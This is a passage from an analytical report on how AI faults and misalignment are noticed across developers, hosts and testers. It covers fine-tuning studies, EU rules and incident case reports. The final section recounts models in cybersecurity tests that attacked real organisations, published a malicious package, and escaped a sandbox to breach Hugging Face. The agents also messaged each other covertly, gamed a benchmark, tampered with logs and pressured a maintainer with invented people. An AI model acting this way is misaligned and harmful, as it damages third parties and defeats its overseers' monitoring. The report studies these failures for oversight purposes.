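Fraser and colleagues describe both models in these experiments as instruction-tuned, but their link for Llama leads to the version that Han and Takahashi list as not yet instruction-tuned. If they used that version, some of the increase may have come from the model learning to answer requests of any kind. This would affect the size of the increase more than the variation between seeds.

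Fraser and colleagues got the opposite result when they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the same two datasets through OpenAI's API. The model fulfilled fewer unsafe requests than before. They saw a safety evaluation mentioned in the record of the fine-tuning job and infer that OpenAI had added its own safeguards. In this distributed pipeline, the customer supplied the data but the upstream company still checked the result. The comparison can't show how much the check helped, because OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes the model.

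Partway through the experiment, OpenAI warned the researchers that it had flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because the test included ten requests for political persuasion. They could not resolve the matter before their deadline, so they dropped those requests. A hospital that tests a product through someone else's API could have the same problem, because the API provider may mistake safety tests for misuse.

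### What refusal tests leave out

The safety scores in both studies mainly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, but failing to refuse is only one kind of misalignment. The scores would miss the hospital assistant's omissions and much of the misbehaviour seen in emergent misalignment.

A model that fails to refuse a request does not always give a harmful answer. When one user asked for insults to use on a relative at dinner, a fine-tuned Llama model produced a harmless remark about the economy, which the benchmark counted as fulfilling the request. Fraser and colleagues recommend measuring how harmful an answer is as well as whether the model gave one.

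Whether a lost refusal counts as misalignment also depends on what people intended. The maker of the Abliterated model wanted it to stop refusing, so to the maker the change is not misalignment. It becomes misalignment when another company builds a product on the model and expects the original safeguards to work. The model's page describes the change, but a buyer further downstream might never see it.

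### What agent developers disclose

Companies could spare their customers some of this testing by publishing their own results, but such results are scarce for agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, collects public information about 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. The agents include general assistants such as ChatGPT Agent, agents that operate a web browser, and platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

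The AI Agent Index found no internal safety results for 25 of its 30 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Developers of highly autonomous agents did only slightly better, disclosing a safety evaluation of the agent itself for four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, according to the Index's *Further Details*. A company might publish tests of the underlying model instead, but those leave out the agent's tools.

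The four agents are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All come from companies that train their own models, while most other agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. This fits the idea that integrated developers test more of the whole system, or at least publish more of those tests. Staufer and colleagues argue that OpenAI can coordinate safety from the model to the finished agent in a way that companies using someone else's model can't.

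But these three companies are also among the largest and most closely watched in the industry, which could explain their disclosures just as well. Controlling the model does not ensure disclosure. The Chinese company Moonshot AI develops its own models, yet it tied with Manus for last place, with public information in only one of eight safety categories, compared with all eight for Claude Code.

The platforms for building agents had the largest gaps, with no information for 66% of their safety entries, compared with 44% for chat assistants. Their developers often leave safeguards to the customer. Nine of the 30 agents also let customers choose among models from several providers, so a published test might not cover the combination a customer uses. Each customer would have to test its own version, which a small business may not know how to do.

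Customers could still notice misbehaviour by reading records of what their agents did. Ten of the agents provide detailed records of their actions and reasoning, and six summarise their reasoning but omit details of tool use. Another 12 don't let users monitor usage, or only notify them when they reach a usage limit. For many business platforms, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether customers can monitor individual runs.

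### What a missing report can mean

A developer that has published no test results for an agent may have done no tests, kept the results to itself or shared them privately with customers. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents themselves. They write "none" only when they could confirm that something did not exist, and "none found" when they could not. They gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% responded, and only four of the 30 entries received substantive comments.

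The index paper's figures on third-party testing also leave four agents unaccounted for, since it reports no information for 23 and documented testing for only three. The counts are therefore best read as a measure of what an outsider could find at the end of 2025, not of how much testing took place.

A private report can be as useful as a public one for noticing faults if it reaches the right people. The hospital needs to know what the medical firm tested, but it doesn't need the report to be public. Outside researchers can also check public reports, and customers can use them to compare products before signing a contract.

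Companies that train base models have also disclosed less by one measure. Their average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much they publish about their models and data, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition changed its criteria and added companies, so the fall does not mean that every company became more secretive. Still, a downstream firm can't count on public documents to learn how a supplier built a model.

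### Who has to look under EU law

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to share information that they would not otherwise publish. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must keep technical documentation for regulators and separate documentation for companies that build on the model. The second set must include the type and origin of the training data.

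Duties to look for dangerous behaviour apply only to models with "systemic risk", a category that by default covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, test them with adversarial prompts, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Providers of smaller open-source models can be exempt from both documentation duties, but must still publish a summary of the training data. The hospital's supplier could therefore build on a free model whose developer had no duty to explain its limitations.

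The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover what happens when another company modifies such a model. In them, the European Commission (2025) treats the modifier as a new provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, it uses a threshold based on compute, the number of operations needed for training:

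compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model.

If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below this threshold. The compute needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the amount of text it processes. Suppose a base model learned from 15 trillion tokens and the medical firm trains it three times on 5,000 answers of 500 tokens each. The firm would use 7.5 million tokens, but reaching the threshold would take about 5 trillion, more than 600,000 times as many. Training on the 6,000 coding examples that made GPT-4o praise the Nazis would also fall far below any such threshold.

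The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking. Compute is a reasonable guide to whether a model has gained major new abilities, but the fine-tuning experiments show that it is a poor guide to whether a model has become misaligned. The criterion is only indicative, so a smaller modification could count if it changed the model enough. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, adds that the guidelines do not specify whether several smaller modifications by the same company count together.

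A modifier that does become a provider has to document only its own changes, including the new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also evaluate the new model and reduce its risks. The European Commission justifies this by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change those risks.

When a modification falls below the threshold, only the original provider has a duty under the model rules to keep documentation up to date. Neither the guidelines' provisions on modifiers nor the European Commission's FAQ makes anyone responsible for documenting a smaller modification by another company. If a medical firm fine-tunes a downloaded model, the original provider may never hear of it unless the licence requires the firm to report back.

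The rules differ when the original provider does the fine-tuning. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the provider's later changes always belong to the same model's lifecycle, during which the provider must keep its documentation up to date. A base-model company without an open-source exemption would therefore have to update its documentation if it trained its own model on the clinicians' answers, whereas the medical firm would have no such duty if it did the same training. Dividing the work in this case removes a duty to record the change, although up-to-date documentation would not by itself reveal the slant in the answers.

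When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, it is less clear whether the customer or the original provider has modified the model. The European Commission decides case by case, and one important factor is who controls the parameters. The API company normally does, so it might count as the modifier and have to update its documents. The duty would then fall on a company that already has what an auditor needs.

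### What changed in 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the model rules on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B both came out before August 2025, so any duties on their providers may not apply until then.

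CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes new guidance from the Commission's AI Office. Part of the guidance covers how responsibility can shift depending on how much a model is modified and who controls the resulting system. The AI Office expects to rely mainly on technical discussions with companies and to use its formal powers when those fail. The discussions could reveal faults without leaving a public record, which would make it hard for outsiders to judge whether the rules work.

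The medical firm may also have duties as the provider of a finished AI system. The EU postponed many of these duties in 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline of the law, rules for one group of high-risk systems now apply from December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products from August 2028. If the hospital assistant counts as part of a medical device, the August 2028 date would probably apply. Until then, any legal duty to test it would have to come from other law, such as medical device law.

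### Whether downstream developers should have to test

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung weigh the case for regulating downstream developers in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The main argument for regulating them directly is that they can add dangerous capabilities to a model or weaken its safeguards. Rules that cover only the original developer may then fail, even if that developer tested its own version carefully.

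However, there are many kinds of downstream developers, and their number is growing. Regulators would struggle to supervise them all, and the cost of complying could discourage small firms from building useful products. One small model on Hugging Face had 845 fine-tuned versions, and some of their makers publish under usernames. A regulator might spend most of its effort on models that almost nobody uses.

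Williams and colleagues also consider placing more duties on original developers, who could restrict which modifications their customers make, for example by screening fine-tuning jobs on their APIs. They expect such rules to be necessary, and think that direct duties on downstream developers may also be justified where those developers can still raise risks to an unacceptable level. Governments could also clarify who is liable for harm, or publish voluntary guidance.

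Duties placed on the original developer work best when it keeps control of the model. A company that offers fine-tuning through an API can check every job, and the auditing agents described earlier checked jobs for about $1 each. A developer that releases a model's weights can't check the fine-tuning others do after downloading them, but it can test before release how easily fine-tuning damages the model.

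Naming one company as the tester would resolve the volunteer's dilemma, but it helps only if that company can find the fault. For a downloaded model, the medical firm is better placed to find it than the original developer. A modest rule could require the firm to run the same tests several times on the original model and its derivative, describe the data it used for training, and give the results to the hospital. The description of the data would serve a similar purpose to the lists of components that some software suppliers provide.

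Such a duty would have drawbacks even if it applied only to firms that sell products. Repeated tests take time, and a firm might choose the easiest benchmark and treat a good score as proof of safety. If the rule were poorly written, a firm could comply by running a standard refusal test on the hospital's assistant that included no questions about side effects. To catch faults in the assistant's answers to such questions, the rule would have to require tests based on the product's purpose and the contents of its training data.

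## Case reports from models served through APIs and connected to outside tools

Several AI companies have published accounts of faults that got past their own checks and reached users. Most include dates, so readers can estimate how long a fault lasted before anyone recognised it. Two of the best-documented cases come from companies that trained the model, ran it and owned the product, so neither had to ask another company for evidence.

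### Two faults at integrated developers

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). This was misalignment because OpenAI's rules for its models discourage sycophancy.

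The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately. One rewarded the model during training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Neumann and Singh describe this kind of interaction between components, but here one company had made and tested all the components.

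The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to trust the users' ratings over the testers' impressions. It had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and researchers there were studying related problems.

OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend after the release and recognised the problem by Sunday, about three days after the release began. The testers had noticed something before the release. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. Users could judge the change only from their own conversations, because OpenAI had not announced the update and its release notes gave too little detail about what had changed.

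User ratings had helped cause this fault and get it approved. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, attributes the fault to too much focus on short-term feedback. Someone rating a single answer may well prefer a flattering one, and the harm may become clear only after many conversations.

Three weeks later, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X. xAI said the change was unauthorised and was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, Gizmodo reported. The new instruction told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In one case, a baseball podcast's account had asked about a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

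Users noticed the public replies the same day, but only xAI could see the prompt that caused them. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's statement that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. xAI has since published Grok's prompts, which lets outsiders check for such changes. It had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident that February (The Decoder, 2025).

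Grok was following its instructions, so this was a failure to control who writes them. The behaviour still counts as misalignment because neither the company nor its users wanted it.

Both companies had access to their own systems, but OpenAI had no test for the fault, and the change to Grok bypassed the people who should have checked it. Owning the whole system did help with the repair, because each company could undo its change without waiting for a supplier.

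### Three faults in how Anthropic served Claude

Serving a model means running it on computers to answer users' requests. Anthropic serves Claude through its own products and API and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, on three kinds of chip. In August and September 2025, three faults made some answers worse, as described in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025):

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change to the way Anthropic distributed traffic made it more common. In the worst hour, it affected 16%. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September.
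- From 25 August, misconfigured servers sometimes produced Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or syntax errors in code. Anthropic found and reversed the mistake on 2 September.
- Also on 25 August, new code for choosing the next token triggered a hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs for a particular chip. The likeliest token sometimes dropped out of consideration. Anthropic reversed the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for another model on 12 September.

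These were serving faults, not misalignment. They are relevant to noticing misalignment because a user sees only a bad answer, not whether the model's training or the server caused it.

Users noticed the decline first. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public record of the incident, credits their reports with helping to identify the bugs. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. Its tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited when engineers could read conversations, especially ones users had not submitted as feedback, so those looking for the cause often could not open Anthropic's records of the bad answers.

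The complaints were also confusing, because each fault had different symptoms and affected different platforms at different rates. If a user's request went to the wrong server, their next one was likely to go there too, so some users got a run of bad answers while others got none.

An earlier workaround had hidden the compiler bug. Engineers added it in December 2024 for a related problem with missing tokens. They removed it the following August because they believed they had fixed the cause, and this exposed the compiler bug. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes software developer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code individually. If Hearn is right, the delay came partly from the lack of an ordinary software check, which has little to do with how many companies were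 involved.

Amazon and Google had little evidence of a problem, because most of the trouble was on Anthropic's own platform. The routing fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% on Google's, and the other two faults affected neither service. In this case, having several hosts offered a way to locate the fault. A customer who sent the same questions to Claude through Anthropic and through Google might have found that only Anthropic's answers had got worse, which would have pointed to how the model was served as the cause.

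### Changes in the software between a model and its user

The software around an agent's model decides, among other things, what the model can see of its earlier work. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces this to three changes that the company had made to the product:

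- On 4 March, it lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster. It told users about this change and reversed it on 7 April after complaints.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour. The agent became forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added limits on the length of answers to the system prompt. These made the agent worse at coding, and Anthropic removed them on 20 April.

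Anthropic quickly confirmed that its API was unaffected, but took more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the memory bug. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use exactly the same version as the public.

Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, while the older Opus 4.6 missed it. The company concluded that its review tool needed access to more code.

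If one company had supplied the model and another the agent, the model company could have reported that its API was working, and the agent company could have reported that its tests had passed. Each would have had a reason to blame the other. At Anthropic, ruling out the API helped narrow the search.

A similar problem could arise with an outside tool. Suppose the supplier of the hospital's drug-interaction checker changes it to return only severe interactions. The assistant stops mentioning moderate ones, although neither the model nor its prompt has changed. The doctors reading its answers can't see what the checker left out, and the supplier, which knows about the change, doesn't see the answers. The medical firm could detect the change by sending the checker the same 50 drug combinations every night and comparing the results. Records of the agent's actions might not help, because many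 agents don't provide detailed ones. None of the documented cases above began with a change by an outside tool supplier.

### Whether an agent calls its tools

The company that hosts an agent's model can affect whether the agent uses a tool at all. Anyone with enough computers can host an open-weight model, and popular ones have many hosts. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, counted 23 companies offering the same DeepSeek models in late 2025. Hosts choose their own software and settings. Many also use quantization, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory.

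The Chinese company Moonshot AI found that its open-weight Kimi K2 models behaved differently on different hosts. According to its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, users had reported odd benchmark scores. The company traced many of these to wrong settings, but then found wider differences between hosts. It built a test that sends each host 4,000 requests and compares the results with those from its own API.

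The test first measures whether the model calls a tool in the same cases as it does on Moonshot's API. The score, known as F1, is

F1 = 2 × calls made by both / (calls made by the host + calls made by Moonshot's API).

The second measure is the share of the host's calls that have a valid format. The table gives some of the results from Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* for one Kimi K2 model on 15 November 2025.

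| Host | Tool calls | F1 | Calls in a valid format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 84% on average in repeat runs | 100% |
| NovitaAI | 1,299 | At least 80% | 100% |
| Together | 1,266 | At least 80% | 72% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 70% | 100% |
| Nebius | 644 | 51% | 84% |

A model's answers vary by chance, so even repeated runs on Moonshot's API do not match perfectly. At an F1 of 84%, a repeat run with the same number of calls would match about 1,070 of the original 1,274. By the same formula, Nebius matched only about 485 and missed about 789. On a second Kimi model, another host, Chutes, instead called tools too often, in 3,657 of the 4,000 requests, compared with 1,958 on Moonshot's API.

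If the hospital's assistant ran on a host with many missed tool calls, it might often answer without consulting the interaction checker. The answer could read just as well, so the doctor would not know the check had been skipped. A host can count badly formatted calls in its own logs, but to count missed calls it needs Moonshot's results, or something similar, to determine when the model should have made one.

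Some of the causes originated with Moonshot, the model's developer. Its API had produced tool-call labels in a format that could confuse the model, but corrected them automatically before passing them back, so the problem appeared only when other companies hosted the model. vLLM is a widely used program for serving models, and its *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends versions of Kimi K2 with updated chat templates, the files that put conversations into the format a model expects.

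Moonshot sells access to Kimi and treats its own API as the correct reference, so it has an interest in finding that competitors do worse. But it publishes the test and half of the sample data for others to use. Its results do not show when each host's fault began, so it is unknown how long the faults went undetected.

Poor tool use is usually a fault in serving, but serving choices can also affect the behaviour safety training is meant to control. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) found that heavy quantization made one small Llama model less willing to fulfil harmful requests and two small Qwen models slightly more willing. A company could test its base model carefully and still not know how the model will behave on someone else's servers. Customers may not know either. The French government's model-comparison website, described in *compar:IA*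 (2026), warns that some hosts may use less precise versions without saying so.

### Whether an API serves the model it names

In a similar academic test, *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from 31 commercial services offering four Llama models with answers from Meta's released parameters. For 11 of the 31 services, the answers differed by more than chance would explain. This does not prove that a host is cheating, because a difference can come from quantization, further fine-tuning or a watermark added to the text.

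Small changes to a model are hard to detect from its text alone. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell a quantized model's answers from the original's, and the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The researchers also point out that a dishonest host could recognise common test questions and send only those to the real model.

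Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look for individual answers that the named model would be unlikely to write. They run their own copy of the model and calculate how surprising each token in the answer is, given what came before. The score for the whole answer is

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

Honest hosts use different settings, which can make all their answers somewhat more or less surprising. The method adjusts for this, then counts the answers with a z above 3. It flags the host if there are more of these than an honest host's settings would produce.

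In simulations with 200 requests, of which about 10% went to a cheaper model, the method caught at least 69% of cases in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged ordinary hosts at most 6.9% of the time, and each audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges. The method almost always missed one substitute, an older version of the same model, when it wrote long answers. The simulations don't measure how often hosts substitute models. The method also requires the model's parameters, so a customer who buys access to Claude or GPT through a reseller can't use it.

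Model substitution looks most common among unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied services that offer models such as GPT-5 in countries where the developers don't sell them. They found 17 such services in the code for 187 research papers and tested eight models on each of three services, using fingerprinting, which identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions. In 11 of the 24 tests, the fingerprint matched a model other than the one advertised. False alarms are unlikely to explain this, because the method wrongly flagged only 3% of honest services in a controlled test. At that rate, 24 tests would produce fewer than one false alarm on average.

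An identity check can also miss a serious fault. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% on medical exam questions through Google's API but about 37% through the resellers, even though fingerprinting identified the correct model on all three services. The researchers could not determine why.

The auditors, not the customers, found these mismatches. The resellers knew where they were sending requests, but the official developer would never see a request that a reseller answered with someone else's model. The duration of the substitutions is unknown, and the study doesn't show that researchers received the wrong models when they did the work for the 187 papers.

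### Obvious faults and subtle ones

The incidents with known dates give some idea of whether users notice obvious faults sooner. The table shows the time from the start of each fault to the first fix, since companies rarely report exactly when someone recognised the problem. Detection can't have taken longer than this. The table leaves out Claude Code's lower reasoning setting, which was a deliberate and announced change.

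| Fault | What users could see | Time to first fix |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's changed prompt | Political claims in unrelated replies | Less than a day |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Flattery and excessive agreement | 3 days |
| Claude Code's length limits | Slightly worse code | 4 days |
| Claude's corrupted output | Foreign characters and syntax errors | 8 days |
| Claude Haiku 3.5's missing tokens | Worse answers at unpredictable times | 10 days |
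| Claude Code's memory bug | Forgetfulness and repetition | 15 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4's misrouted requests | Worse answers for some users | 30 days |

The most obvious fault ended soonest and one of the subtlest lasted longest, but other differences could explain this. Grok's replies, for example, were public. The routing fault lasted 24 days while it affected 0.8% of requests, but only six more days after it became common, so the number of people affected may matter as much as how obvious a fault is. Claude Code's length limits did only slight damage, yet Anthropic found the problem in four days because it was already investigating complaints and ran a broader set of tests. Seven faults at three companies are too few to separate these influences.

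The record also leaves out every fault that nobody noticed. Suppose 100 obvious faults and 100 subtle ones reach users, and people eventually notice 90 of the obvious ones and 10 of the subtle ones. Obvious faults would then make up 90% of known incidents, although they were half of all faults. Known detection lags would also understate how long faults last before anyone notices them, because they exclude faults that are still unnoticed. For example, an assistant that omits the side effects of one manufacturer's drugs could go unrecorded for years.

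Companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote detailed accounts of their own mistakes, but a small host might fix a wrong setting without telling anyone. The cases therefore can't show whether integrated developers have more faults than distributed pipelines, or find them sooner.

Audits of hosts avoid part of this problem because they can test every service on a list, including those that nobody has complained about. This let Gao and colleagues report a rate, 11 differences in 31, instead of only a count of complaints. But these audits compare each host with a version of the model that the auditors assume is correct. If the base model itself were misaligned, every faithful host would reproduce the fault and pass.

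## The 2026 incidents in outsourced and in-house cybersecurity testing

Case reports normally leave out faults that nobody noticed, but in July 2026 Anthropic found some by searching its old test records. Its models had attacked real organisations months earlier while taking cybersecurity tests. Other developers soon reported similar cases. Some of the tests ran in an outside company's environment and others in the developer's own, so the cases allow a rough comparison between work divided among companies and work kept within one.

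### Anthropic's models in a partner's test environment

Developers test how well a new model could carry out a cyberattack to learn what safeguards it needs. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of information, called the flag. Anthropic used some exercises built by Irregular, a security-testing company based in Tel Aviv.

Anthropic's prompt told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Irregular's environment did have internet access. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company puts this down to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says that neither side knew. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag, and the models ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in released versions. Three incidents followed:

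- In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get the flag from its practice target, found a real company of almost the same name online and attacked it. It reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, a public registry of Python code. PyPI removed it within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Through one of them, the model got into a security company's database.
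- An internal research model lost its practice target when the machine shut down on schedule. It went looking for a replacement and broke into an unrelated company's system, but stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers normally check that an invented company name does not belong to a real company. They missed this match because the real company's website was not widely known. Irregular traces the problem to a single exercise, but Anthropic describes a different exercise for each incident. Both companies say the internet connection was unintended.

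### How Anthropic found them

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. On 23 July, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began searching its transcripts, the records of what its models had written and done. By the next day it had identified the three incidents, which involved six of the 141,006 runs in the search.

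Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations on 27 July. It had reached two of them by 30 July, when it published its account, and neither had noticed the attack. The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so it took at least 12 weeks to detect.

Before July, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Sampling works badly for events this rare. Even a perfect reviewer who read 1,000 of the 141,006 transcripts at random would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of the six. The reviewer would have had to read about 15,400 for a 50% chance.

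The July search also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic had relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and they overlooked the set of tests that contained it, which also had internet access. Anthropic found this set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. By then, the incident had gone unrecognised for at least six months.

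In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its practice target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a misconfiguration in Anthropic's own test software blocked the command. The model tried seven more times during the run. It also broke into an outside organisation's system, which it mistook for part of the exercise.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. According to Anthropic's September assessment, this search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

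That result does not rule out less serious cases. In October, Anthropic disclosed further unintended activity by its agents. The agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's website, according to a New York Times report quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a public log of such incidents.

### The same partner's other customers

Irregular tested models for several of Anthropic's competitors. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) lists one case involving OpenAI's models and another involving Meta's. OpenAI reported its case on 4 August. The fictional target in that case again shared its name with a real website. Meta confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark model had exploited a security flaw at another company. Irregular attributes the later disclosures to the same underlying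 problem that Anthropic had reported.

Google had a similar case. Willison quotes reports that Gemini got into three companies' systems in May during a test run by Irregular, and that it stopped each time after identifying the company as real. Google knew about this in July but confirmed it only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked. Google said the intrusions caused no harm and did not warrant disclosure.

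Four developers therefore had models that reached real organisations during tests with the same partner, Irregular. Any of them could have protected the others by warning Irregular. Apparently none did before Anthropic's search, since Anthropic says Irregular did not know about the open connection until then. This resembles the volunteer's dilemma, but there is no evidence that any developer held back because it expected another to check. They may all have believed that the environment was closed.

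A shared supplier also made the problem easier to trace once someone had found it. Irregular could search its logs of other customers' runs, which no single customer could have done. There is no public information on how quickly each customer learned of its own case.

### OpenAI's in-house test

Irregular stressed that its cases did not involve a "sandbox escape", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). A sandbox is a sealed environment for running software. OpenAI's models did escape from one that OpenAI built and ran itself, although it included a program made by another company, JFrog, to supply the agents with software packages. The agents found previously unknown flaws in that program and used them to reach the internet.

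OpenAI was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives an unusually full record of who noticed what:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff or systems noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
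| About 26 May | An internal team saw agents leaving each other messages on the package server and reaching the internet without permission | No response reported |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert led responders to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the server to communicate | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | After the server failed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | Took it offline, tightened its settings and resumed testing on 7 July |
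| 17 July | OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had reported an intrusion | Asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Another alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems | Investigated and stopped the test |
| 20 July | Evidence linked the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion | Told Hugging Face and began containing the damage |

The agents got into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. By then, OpenAI had seen agents misuse the package server three times. In terms of the four steps of noticing, the signal existed and people had access to it, but they treated it as a series of technical faults. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages, and that it could have responded faster to some early signals. The alert that stopped the test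 came 54 days after the first sighting.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, five days before OpenAI named its own models as the source. Hugging Face attributed the attack to autonomous AI agents but could not identify the model behind them. It first tried to use commercial AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The providers' safeguards blocked this because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own computers instead.

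On 20 July, Hugging Face and OpenAI compared their findings and connected the attack Hugging Face could see to the agents OpenAI could see. Login details that OpenAI had recovered from its agents' files matched some that Hugging Face had already replaced, and Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. The companies made the match less than a day after OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about its own findings.

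*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a later investigation of the agents' behaviour by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between 7 and 13 July. They developed a general way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. These efforts included attempts to tamper with logs, which would make a developer's own records less reliable evidence.

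Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and concentrated on a single week in July, according to METR's text, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. Outsiders have since found traces of earlier activity. In September, researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a registry of software packages, in May. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own sites and found unauthorised edits by OpenAI's agents that also appear to date from May. OpenAI may have known about some of this without disclosing it, but running a test in-house did not ensure that the developer was the first to report what its models had done.

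### A government tester that noticed in three days

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident in late July. Its testers ran seven models as agents on two practice networks, in 122 runs. They had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unauthorised actions in ten of those runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

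In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented people to vouch for the code and pressed the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

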